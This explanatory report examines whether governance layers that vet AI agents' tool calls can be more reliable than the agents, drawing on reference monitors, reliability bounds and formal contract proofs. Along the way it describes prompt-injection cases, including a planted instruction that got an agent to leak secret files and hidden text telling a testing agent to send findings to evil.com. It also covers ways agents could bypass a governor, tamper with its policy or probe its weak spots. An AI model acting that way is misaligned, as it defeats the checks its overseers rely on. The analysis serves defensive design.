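# Whether a governance layer can be more reliable than the AI agents it governs, and how its own correctness is verified

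## What is a governance layer, and why does its correctness matter so much?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Someone gives it a task in ordinary words, and the model chooses one step at a time, such as querying a database, running a command, sending an email or moving money, without fixing the order or number of steps in advance. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) conclude in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the same agent may take a different route each time it is given the same task, so no single behaviour can be verified before the agent is switched on.

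The model interacts with the world through tools, which are ordinary functions, such as one that issues a refund. The model calls a tool by writing text that names the function and fills in its parameters. Other software reads this text and runs the function. A governance layer, or governor, is a component that checks each proposed action against a set of rules before it runs, and either allows or blocks it.

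### One refund request

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, an interview with Gourab Basu of the software vendor meshIQ, gives the example of a company that lets an agent handle refunds. Refunds below 100 dollars go through automatically, and those above 100 dollars need a person's confirmation.

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a $140 refund. The agent looks up the order, concludes that the customer is right, and produces a call to the refund tool with the amount (140), the currency (US dollars) and the reason ("damaged"). Before any money moves, the software holds this call at what is called the enforcement point. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system in which the enforcement point is a hook, which is code that the agent's framework runs before every tool call. The framework must wait for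 the hook's answer.

The hook passes the call to the decision engine, a program that takes a policy and a proposed action and returns a verdict. The policy is the company's rules in a form that a machine can evaluate. Uchibeke's sample policy for refunds, about twenty lines long, requires the call to state an amount, a currency and a reason code. The engine denies the call if the amount exceeds the limit, the currency is not on the supported list, or the reason code is not on the permitted list.

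The limit is 100 dollars, so a refund of 140 meets the first condition. The engine returns "deny" with a code for the reason, the refund tool never runs, and the agent can tell the customer why. For a refund of 60 dollars, the engine would check in order whether the agent's credential is active, whether it covers refunds, whether there is a policy for refunds, and whether any denial condition holds. The refund would pass every check, so the engine would return "allow" and the hook would release the call. The exchange took a median of 53 milliseconds in Uchibeke's measurements. No language model takes part in the decision, so the same inputs always produce the same verdict. Basu's version has a third verdict, which pauses the call until a person confirms it. Uchibeke's specification also includes a third verdict like this, but his reference implementation does not yet.

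The company could instead put the rule in the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads together with the customer's message. The model will usually obey, but if it doesn't, nothing stops the call from releasing the money. According to Kaptein and colleagues, prompting makes a violation less likely but does not enforce the rule.

A prompt rule can fail because it drops out of the agent's input. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the older part of their history with a summary to save space. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how this affects nine rules over 1,323 sessions with seven models. No model broke a rule while it was still in the input, but after one round of summarising, the models broke the rule in 30 percent of sessions. For a ban on purchases above 100 dollars, the rate rose by 43 percentage points. This failure has a simple fix. In a smaller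 test with three models, Chen found no increase when the rule was in the system message, a part of the input that the framework did not summarise.

Manipulation is harder to fix that way. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, asked an agent to summarise a document in which an attacker had planted instructions to email top-secret files to an outside address. Although its prompt prohibited leaking data, the agent leaked the files in all five trials. When a governor outside the model enforced the rule, the agent leaked them in none. Five trials with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, are poor evidence of how often a current agent would fall for this attack. But the design carries over to stronger models, because the governor's decision did not depend on whether the agent recognised the attack.

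### The reference monitor

The idea is half a century older than these agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it worried that a malicious user with a legitimate login could write programs to subvert the operating system from inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The design carries over almost unchanged to AI agents, with the agent in place of the user's program and the refund tool in place of the data.

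Anderson set three conditions, and gave a reason for each.

The mechanism must always be invoked. Anderson reasoned that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standards. The requirement to always invoke the mechanism is now called complete mediation, after a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) explains that mediation of an agent is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the mechanism. An agent that holds the payment provider's password and can run its own commands can issue refunds without the refund tool, so a hook on that tool will not stop it.

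The mechanism must also be tamper-proof, a requirement Anderson considered obvious. An agent that can edit the policy file can raise its own limit to 10,000 dollars.

Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Since the monitor *is* the security of the system, there is no basis for certifying anything unless someone can establish that the monitor works in all cases. Anderson had little faith in the alternative of hiring "tiger teams" to break in. They can prove that a flaw exists by succeeding, but if they fail, he wrote, the security of the system remains unknown.

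Anderson then compared a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635, with the three conditions. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check for most of the operating system's work, including work on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, he pointed to the number of successful break-ins.

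More than fifty years later, *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three tests to the defences of AI agents. A rule in the prompt fails all three. The model may not follow it; planted text can override it, because the rule shares the model's input with the text it should control; and nobody can verify its effect, which depends on the inner workings of a neural network. A check outside the model can pass, but Li and colleagues call external placement necessary rather than sufficient, because a check protects only the path it sits on.

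The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee fails if the component fails, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it. In Uchibeke's system, the trusted computing base consists of the framework that calls the hook, the decision engine, and the keys that sign credentials and records. Palumbo and colleagues list the code that intercepts actions, the machinery that records which events influenced which, and the monitor itself. They also assume that the policy expresses what its author wanted. Neither list includes the agent, which Palumbo and colleagues treat as a black box that may attempt any action.

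### The principle, and who holds it

If every action passes through the governor, an agent's error does harm only when the governor allows the action. The governor is therefore the part that must be correct, which is the principle this report examines.

An experiment by Uchibeke illustrates why the content of a governance layer's rules matters. He invited outsiders to talk an agent into unauthorised actions and offered a bounty of 5,000 dollars. Under a permissive policy, persuasion worked 74.6 percent of the time. Under a restrictive one, a comparable group of attackers made 879 attempts and none succeeded. The exact contrast deserves some caution because Uchibeke's company makes the product and the two groups were similar rather than identical. But both groups faced a policy, and the content of the rules kept the second group out, while looser rules let the first group exploit the agent's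 gullibility.

Anderson's successors in computer security have largely taken the principle for granted, and most designers of agent monitors have adopted it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes as standard a threat model in which the attacker can steer the agent and knows the full policy but cannot bypass the monitor or change the rules. A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), treats reliability as partly dependent on whether software enforces the constraints mechanically or relies on the model to follow them. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) reaches the same conclusion using an example from medicine. He observes that institutions require a verified patient record, an interaction check and a valid licence before a controlled drug changes hands, but nobody supervises the physician's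 reasoning. His agents can likewise plan freely, but they have no authority of their own to execute a high-risk action.

Cloud providers have also adopted this view. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises customers to treat the language model as an untrusted actor, to put the check outside both the agent and its tools, and to block everything that no policy expressly allows. It adds that this approach works at scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent.

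Relying on the governance layer instead of the agent for correctness gains nothing if the layer is just as hard to get right. How much it lowers the probability of failure depends on how often the two fail together.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) argues that with agents the central question shifts from correctness to governance, because nobody can rule out an agent's failure in advance. That holds for the agent, but correctness is still the central question for the governance layer itself. In *Frontier Questions 001*, a post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, Shuqin Amberg asks who verifies the governance software, which may contain errors, change over time and run under different settings in different organisations. One commenter replied that engineers should treat it like any other high-assurance component, such as a cryptographic module or the core of an operating system.

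The main doubt about the principle is that an agent can do harm using only actions the policy allows. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives the example of an agent that collects 200 customer records through separately authorised queries and ends up with a bulk export that no individual user is allowed to make. The governance layer is also built by fallible people or models.

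### Two kinds of error, four places to make them

A governor can make two kinds of error. A missed violation is a forbidden action that it allows, such as the 140-dollar refund. A false block is an acceptable action that it stops, such as a refund to the customer with a legitimate claim for 60 dollars. Either error is easy to eliminate alone. For example, a governor that denies everything never misses a violation. A figure for one error therefore means little without a figure for the other.

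Palumbo and colleagues report that their governor cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. But when nobody was attacking, the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, where a blocked agent received the reason for the denial and could try again, the same system raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent.

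Either kind of error can arise in four places: what the governor sees, the policy, the engine, and the operation of the whole.

The engine judges a description of an action, so even a flawless engine can return the wrong verdict if the description is incomplete or false. In an example from AWS, a discount depends on the customer's tier, which comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, and on the order size, which comes from the model's own tool call. Violations can also go undetected. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper about robots, the component that watches for violations missed 38.7 percent of them.

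The policy may not express what its writers meant. Basu's refund rule covers amounts below 100 dollars and amounts above 100 dollars, but not a refund of exactly 100. A listener would hardly notice the gap, but a machine-readable policy has to either allow or block that refund, and Uchibeke's "greater than" allows it. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the policy as written, so if the policy permits something unsafe, the governor will permit it too.

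The engine may contain a bug. For example, if it compared amounts as text instead of numbers, it would refuse a $90 refund under a $100 limit, because "9" sorts after "1".

A governor can also fail in operation. It may crash, run with an outdated policy, or never receive the agent's calls because someone forgot to install the hook. Its operators must decide beforehand whether it fails open, letting actions through while it is down, or fails closed, stopping them. Uchibeke's system fails closed unless an operator chooses otherwise, for example during a migration. The robot framework in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* also fails closed by default, though the paper concedes that halting may itself cause a failure in time-critical work.

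## Can a governor be more reliable than the agents it governs?

A governor has to err less often than the agent, and in different cases, but it need not be more intelligent. Suppose a customer-service agent proposes a forbidden refund in 1 of every 100 requests, and the governor, tested separately, gives a wrong verdict in 1 of every 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one forbidden refund let through per 100,000 requests, but this assumes the governor is no more likely to err on requests the agent gets wrong than on any others.

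The governor will often be more likely to err on requests where the agent errs. Suppose 2 percent of requests are hard, say because the order involves two currencies and an earlier partial refund. The agent errs on half of these and the governor on one in twenty, and neither errs on the easy requests. Their overall error rates are then 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but they err together on 1 request in 2,000, fifty times as often as you would get by multiplying the two rates.

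### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams write the same program from the same specification, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, each extra version cuts the failure rate steeply. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

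Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, evaluates fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests. A difference in any of 241 output values counted as a failure.

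Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Roughly half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, handled the case where the angle is zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification, which they had cleaned up after an earlier experiment.

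Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence does not hold for this application, so a calculation that assumes it will overestimate reliability. They did not conclude that voting is useless. Some proponents of the technique attacked the work anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate accounts of what they had done and written.

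Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Of the programs produced by 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 passed the screening, and more than half of those never failed in a million tests. Among the rest, failures again coincided: two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. Switching vendors did little to prevent this, since 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent software failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still helped: the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

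In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, a telecom engineer gives the rule of thumb that guardrails and the AI they guard should come from separate AI systems, much as developers and testers should be different people. The rule is sensible. The repeated experiment suggests that separate origins add some reliability, but less than multiplying the two rates would predict.

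### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is valid. Their idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was only that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions that call for the system to act). The backup is hard-wired and does so little that one might claim it has no design faults.

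Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of that, so they assign it a probability. The probability of imperfection is the share of programs with at least one critical fault, among all those that the same kind of team might have produced for the same job using the same methods.

Let pA be the probability that an AI agent proposes a forbidden action on a random request, and let pB be the probability that the governor is imperfect. Harm is possible only when the agent proposes a forbidden action and the governor is imperfect. A perfect governor stops any forbidden action the agent proposes, and if the agent proposes none, there is nothing to stop.

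An imperfect governor would probably still catch most violations. Littlewood and Rushby give it no credit for that, and assume that it misses every one. The assumption can only make the answer too pessimistic, so:

P(harm) ≤ P(agent errs and governor is imperfect)

Now comes the step that fails for ordinary pairs of programs. Whether the governor has a fault somewhere is a fixed fact about it, the same on every request. Someone who learned that fact would know nothing new about whether the agent will err on the next request. The two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

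P(harm) ≤ pA × pB

If an agent errs on 1 request in 100 and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the governor is imperfect, a forbidden action gets through on at most 1 request in 100,000.

The result looks the same as the tempting one, but the 1 in 1,000 is now the chance that the governor has *any* critical fault, which is a much stronger claim than that it errs on 1 request in 1,000. A governor known to err at that rate is certainly imperfect, so its pB is 1 and the bound is just the agent's own 1 in 100.

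Hard cases don't affect the argument, because a perfect governor does not fail on them and the calculation already treats an imperfect one as failing whenever the agent does. When both channels are fallible, the probability that they fail together is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same requests are difficult for both. In the example with 2 percent hard requests, the covariance accounts for 49 of every 50 joint errors. In practice, this covariance is rarely known and hard to estimate.

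The two probabilities also need different evidence. Testers can estimate pA by running the agent on realistic random requests, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to about 1 failure in 10,000. Evidence about pB comes from formal proof, close scrutiny of the design, and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby think values of pB between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, though they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such numbers. Testing the agent and governor together instead would take about 300,000 realistic requests without a failure to show a joint failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95 percent confidence, and the number of requests grows in proportion as the target gets stricter. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments also cannot justify assuming independence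 at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

### Doubt about the two numbers

The bound holds if an assessor knows pA and pB, but in practice the assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can still be dependent. For example, testers who see an agent misread the refund rule may suspect that whoever wrote the governor's policy misread it too.

Littlewood and Rushby handle it by setting aside a probability C that some flaw affects both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared faulty sensor. If there is such a flaw, they assume that the system fails every time. The bound becomes, to a close approximation:

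P(harm) ≤ C + pA × pB

They suggest a C of 1 in 100,000 for a well-designed pair of safety channels. British nuclear guidance recommends the same figure as the limit for claims about common causes. Adding C doubles the figure in the refund example to 2 in 100,000. The total also can't fall below C, so a governor ten times less likely to be imperfect would lower it only to 1.1 in 100,000.

For a company's refund agent, C is probably much larger than for a reactor, because the same people may write the agent's prompt and the governor's policy, and the same order database may feed both. If C is 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1 in 1,000 however good the governor is. That is still ten times better than the agent alone, but most of the remaining risk comes from what the two share, and perfecting the governor's code will not reduce that risk.

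Another method, from Littlewood and Povyakalo, avoids C with the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 percent sure that pA is below 1 in 100, and 90 percent sure that pB is below 1 in 1,000, can be at least 85 percent sure that the bound is below 1 in 100,000. The rule sets no limit on how bad things could be in the other 15 percent. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an assessor is 95 percent sure of two very good numbers, but the expected failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 20, because nothing rules out certain failure in the remaining 5 percent. If the assessor is also certain that the complex channel's failure rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and the simple channel's probability of imperfection is no worse than 1 in 10, the maximum drops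 to about 5 in a million, so these modest limits are worth more here than ambitious claims that leave some doubt.

### Nearly perfect

It is hard to show by testing that a program is perfect, because one that has run for years without failing may still have a fault that comes up once in ten million demands. Zhao and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. They call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is below some threshold ε, chosen so small that the channel will probably never fail in its lifetime. If a reactor's protection system faces two demands a year for fifty years, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99 percent chance that it never fails.

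If pB now stands for the probability that the governor is not even quasi-perfect, the bound is:

P(harm) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The extra term covers a quasi-perfect governor whose rare failures all occur on requests where the agent also errs. Even then, the two cannot fail together more often than the governor fails.

In return, tests without a failure lower the ceiling on pB. In one illustrative calculation, Zhao and colleagues set ε at one in a million and start from 90 percent confidence that the channel is perfect, which puts the ceiling at 10 percent. It falls to 4.7 percent after 1,000 demands without a failure, to 2.5 percent after 100,000, and to about one in a million after 10 million. No reactor will ever face 10 million demands, but a governor made of ordinary code could process that many test cases in days. The cases would have to resemble real requests, and someone would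 have to know the correct verdict for each.

### Monitors that act when they should not

So far this section has considered only missed violations. Littlewood and Rushby also analyse "monitored architectures", in which one channel does all the work and a simple monitor can only raise an alarm. This arrangement is closer to a governor and its agents than a pair of reactor shutdown systems is. The bound on missed violations keeps the same form, but false alarms are different because the monitor alone can cause them.

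A missed violation requires both an error by the agent and a fault in the governor, while a false block requires only the governor's fault. Since most requests are acceptable, there are also many more chances for a false block. Littlewood and Rushby find that a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect is good enough against missed violations. For false alarms they want something like one in a million, unless a false alarm does little harm or testing shows that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise one.

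American Airlines Flight 903 illustrates the danger. In May 1997, its pilots were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. A monitor on board treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and took such readings as evidence of a fault in the aircraft's data bus. The readings were accurate, but the monitor triggered a reset of the bus, and the pilots' main instruments went blank for a while during the recovery. The monitor checked exactly the property its designers had chosen, so a proof that it did so correctly would not have prevented the failure.

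Suppressing false alarms can also block real warnings. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel was issuing correct commands, but they never reached the pumps. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the warning system blocked its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. They would have preferred a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

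They conclude that, in general, a monitor should check what the whole system must keep safe rather than repeat the requirements of the component it watches. For refunds, that would mean checking the total amount a customer has received as well as whether each call is within its limit.

### Flying software that nobody can verify

Aviation also uses monitors to let an aircraft fly with a controller too complex to verify. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that normally flies the aircraft, a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly verified, and a small piece of switching logic. The switching logic monitors the aircraft's state and transfers control to the simple controller if the complex one is about to put the aircraft in an unsafe state.

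The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The switch has to act while the plain controller can still recover, so engineers first work out the set of states from which recovery is possible, then put the boundary inside that set. If a drone must stay within a permitted area, the boundary has to leave it room to turn. The safety argument rests on the boundary, the switch, the plain controller and the sensors that feed them, so nobody needs to know how the complex controller makes its choices. Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM published a practice for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. For airliners, the guidelines that Littlewood and Rushby cite suggest that a system can reach Level A, the most demanding level of assurance, with a working channel built only to Level C if its monitor meets Level A.

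Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for the same approach to AI. Classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical component. They consider that infeasible for machine learning, so they want less complex systems to guard it.

An agent that works with a company's software is in one way easier to guard than an aircraft. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Simplex needs a second controller that can fly it. When a governor denies a refund, usually nothing happens, which is safe unless the agent was partway through a task such as moving records between databases. But it is harder to define which states the agent's system can recover from, because engineers have no equations for a company's email and accounts like those they use to calculate an aircraft's recoverable states.

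### Agents that adapt

An agent that tries another way after being denied may come close to looking for weaknesses in the governance layer, and so may an attacker who is steering the agent. A reactor does not do this to its own protection system, so it is unclear whether the bound still holds for agents.

It survives more than one might expect. If the agent keeps making forbidden proposals at the same rate but directs them all at the governor's one weak spot, the bound still holds, because it already assumes that an imperfect governor catches nothing. It breaks if the weak spot makes forbidden proposals more *frequent*. The derivation relied on the agent's error rate being the same whether or not the governor has a fault. Without that assumption, all that remains is:

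P(harm) ≤ pB × P(agent errs, given that the governor is imperfect)

An agent that found a fault and exploited it on every request would raise the last factor to 1. The bound in the refund example would then be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The agent's normal good behaviour would no longer reduce the risk, so safety would depend entirely on the governor having no such fault. Testing can establish little about this, since the 879 failed attempts against Uchibeke's restrictive policy rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 1 in 300. That calculation also assumes a fixed success rate, which would not hold for attackers who learn from each other's failures.

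An agent's adaptation can make its monitor less effective even when nobody intends it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that could brake in an emergency. They saved the network at successive stages of its training and had each version drive the same routes until it crashed or arrived. Then they replayed each crash with the monitor switched on for the last two seconds, to see whether it would have prevented the accident. Further training of the network could make the monitor prevent a smaller share of crashes. A round of training could even make the car less safe with the monitor, although the network drove more safely without it.

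A governor can let more violations through after the agent improves, because the better agent may make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a company forbids refunding any customer more than $100, and its governor checks each call separately. In one month, the agent makes 100 forbidden proposals. The governor stops 99 of them, which are single refunds over the limit, but misses one that is split into two smaller payments. A new model makes only ten forbidden proposals, but all of them are split refunds, so the governor misses them all and violations rise from one to ten.

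A catch rate measured with one model is therefore a poor guide to the catch rate with the next, and model versions change every few months. Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids this problem because it does not use a catch rate. But the bound helps only if the governor might be perfect, and the governor in this example could not be, because it could not recognise a split refund.

### Is a real governor simple enough?

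Littlewood and Rushby think a claim of perfection is most plausible for a channel that is very simple or has a machine-checked proof, and preferably both. Even if a refund policy is only twenty lines long, the claim has to cover the whole channel, including the hook, the engine (often far longer than the policy) and the data they rely on.

The claim is also fragile. Littlewood and Rushby hold that if final testing or verification reveals a single fault, the claim fails and the whole channel must be replaced. A company that patches its governor every month shows each time that the previous version was not perfect, and each new version needs its own argument.

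How plausible the claim is depends mostly on what the governor has to guarantee. A program could well enforce "no single refund above 100 dollars" correctly every time, since it only has to compare two numbers, but "no unreasonable refund" requires judgement. For general-purpose agents, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, concede that correct behaviour is hard to specify and that checking it will probably take more AI. They ask for checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. A governor of that kind can have a low error rate but can hardly be considered perfect, so the covariance and the problem of shared hard cases apply again.

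A sensible design would therefore split the policy. The bound can apply to the narrow rules that ordinary code enforces, if pA counts only violations of those rules. Claims about the rest of the policy have to depend on weaker evidence.

### One governor, a thousand agents

Companies seldom build a governor for each agent. Suppose 1,000 agents each handle 1,000 requests a day and propose a forbidden action on 1 request in 100, for a total of 10,000 forbidden proposals a day. If each agent had its own separately built governor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, then on average one governor would be faulty and up to about ten violations would get through each day. If all the agents share one governor with the same chance of being imperfect, the average is the same, but there is a 99.9 percent chance that nothing ever gets through and a 0.1 percent chance that up to 10,000 violations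 get through every day until someone notices.

The bound of 1 in 100,000 is an average, so it holds in both cases. But the difference matters to a company that can absorb ten bad refunds a day but not 10,000.

Building a thousand different governors would be very expensive and might not prevent shared faults, since Knight and Leveson's students readily made the same mistakes when working separately. A company can also afford to verify one shared governor far more thoroughly than a thousand, and one repair protects every agent. A cheaper form of diversity is to run two separately written engines and allow an action only if both agree. The Airbus A310's slat and flap controls similarly use two programs on different processors and disconnect if the outputs differ by too much. A governor built this way would miss a violation only if both engines were at fault on the same request, but it would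 produce more false blocks.

Sharing a governor also makes rare faults appear sooner. An input that one agent would meet once in three years reaches a fleet of 1,000 about once a day. This makes quasi-perfection much harder to achieve. The reactor channel needed an ε of 1 in 10,000 for a 99 percent chance of running fifty years without a failure. A governor that handles a million requests a day would need about 1 in 36 billion for the same chance of running one year without a failure. Testing cannot establish a rate that low, so the case for such a governor would have to rest mainly on proof.

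## What can be proved about a governor without trusting the agents?

A proof has an advantage even where tests are feasible, because it can cover every sequence of actions that any agent might propose, including an agent that probes for weaknesses or is controlled by an attacker. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for agents that test websites for security holes. These agents are difficult to govern because a request that is legitimate when sent to a client's server is an attack when sent to anyone else's.

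### Events, traces and contracts

An event is one attempted action. Its record includes the kind of action (a network request, file access or program execution), the details, the time and the agent responsible. For a network request, the details include the destination, method and size, but not the content. A trace is the ordered list of events so far.

A contract is a policy with a fixed form. It permits an event only if the event meets five conditions, given the trace so far:

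1. The target is in scope.
2. The action is on the list of allowed actions.
3. The action is not on the list of forbidden actions, which overrides the allowed list.
4. The cost of the event, added to the cost of everything already in the trace, stays within every budget.
5. Any data that the event is declared to disclose goes to a permitted recipient.

A trace satisfies the contract if every event in it met all five conditions when it happened, judged against the events before it.

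### An authorised web audit

In the example that David and colleagues use, a client hires a security firm to test all subdomains of example.com. The agent may send only GET and HEAD requests, which ask a server for a page or for the page's headers. It may not touch local files or start programs. It has a budget of 10,000 requests, and its reports may go only to the operator's dashboard. The agent then attempts six requests:

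| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GET api.example.com/users | Allow | Meets all five conditions |
| HEAD login.example.com | Allow | Meets all five conditions |
| GET api.example.com/admin | Allow | In scope, though the server answers with a redirect to admin.example-corp.com |
| GET admin.example-corp.com | Deny | A different domain, so out of scope |
| POST api.example.com/login, carrying attack code | Deny | POST is not an allowed method |
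| GET evil.com/collect, carrying data | Deny | Out of scope, and not a permitted recipient |

The last request came from hidden text planted on a page of the client's site, which told the agent to send all the vulnerabilities it had found to evil.com. The monitor does not have to detect the trick, because evil.com is out of scope whatever the agent's reason for contacting it.

Only allowed events enter the trace, so the agent has now used three of its 10,000 requests. The monitor will allow the 10,000th and deny the next one.

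### The proof

Suppose an agent proposes any finite list of events, one after another. The monitor checks each proposal against the contract and the trace so far. If the proposal meets the five conditions, the event happens and is added to the trace. Otherwise, the event doesn't happen and the trace stays the same. By the theorem, the resulting trace always satisfies the contract.

The proof is by induction: the claim holds at the start, and no single step can break it.

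At the start, the trace is empty, so it contains no event that could break a condition.

Now suppose the trace satisfies the contract after some number of proposals, and the agent makes one more. If the monitor denies the proposal, the trace does not change and still satisfies the contract. If the monitor allows it, the new event meets all five conditions, because the monitor only allows events that do. The earlier events still meet the conditions too, because whether an event meets them depends only on that event and those before it. So the longer trace also satisfies the contract.

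"The trace satisfies the contract" is therefore an invariant, a statement that stays true whatever sequence of allowed actions occurs.

This proof assumes nothing about how the agent chooses its proposals, so it holds even if the agent is careless, obeys planted instructions, or chooses each proposal after studying the last denial. An agent that adapts to denials could break Littlewood and Rushby's bound, but if the governor behaves like the monitor in the theorem, it has no fault for the agent to find.

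Three things do appear in the argument, and David and colleagues name them as the trusted computing base:

- **The monitor** must apply the five conditions correctly.
- **The interception** must bring every event to the monitor, correctly described, before it happens, and a denial must actually stop it. Whether real systems achieve this is an empirical question.
- **The contract** must express what the operator wants. The theorem would hold equally well for a contract with the wrong domain in it.

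The theorem is useful mainly because it reduces the question of whether an agent will behave to three questions about ordinary engineering. Its proof is short, and a sceptic could call the theorem almost circular, since a monitor that admits only what the contract permits will produce a trace that the contract permits. David and colleagues also used Lean, a small program that verifies each step of a formal proof, to check the theorem, but the check covers only a mathematical model of a monitor. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the model is perfect, and a real governor's probability of imperfection is the chance that it falls short of the model on any of the three questions.

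The theorem also doesn't rule out false blocks, since an empty trace satisfies every contract. The example contract may block too much. Read literally, it lets the agent report to the dashboard only if the dashboard has an example.com address and accepts reports by GET.

Operators can combine contracts without a new proof. If the client's rules and the security firm's rules both apply, the combined contract covers only the scope they share, allows only the actions both allow, forbids everything either one forbids, and sets each budget to the lower of the two. David and colleagues prove that a trace satisfying the combined contract satisfies both originals, as long as the two track the same resources and count costs and disclosures the same way.

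### Rules that no such monitor can enforce

If an event breaks any of the five conditions, the violation shows up at that event and nothing later can undo it. Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce safety properties but no other rules. Such a monitor sees only the past of a single run and has to act after a finite number of steps. Whether a run breaks an enforceable rule must therefore depend on that run alone, and every violation must be detectable by some definite step.

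This excludes rules that something must eventually happen. Suppose a seller must eventually serve every customer who has paid. No trace breaks this rule, because the seller might still serve the customer at the next step. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but as Schneider points out, the seller can then do nothing. Likewise, a governor can stop a refund agent from sending a rude answer to a complaint but cannot make it send a good one.

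Adding a deadline turns such a rule into a safety property, although the monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If nobody may wait more than 60 seconds, a violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing. It could, however, enforce a limit of 60 program steps by halting the program before the 61st.

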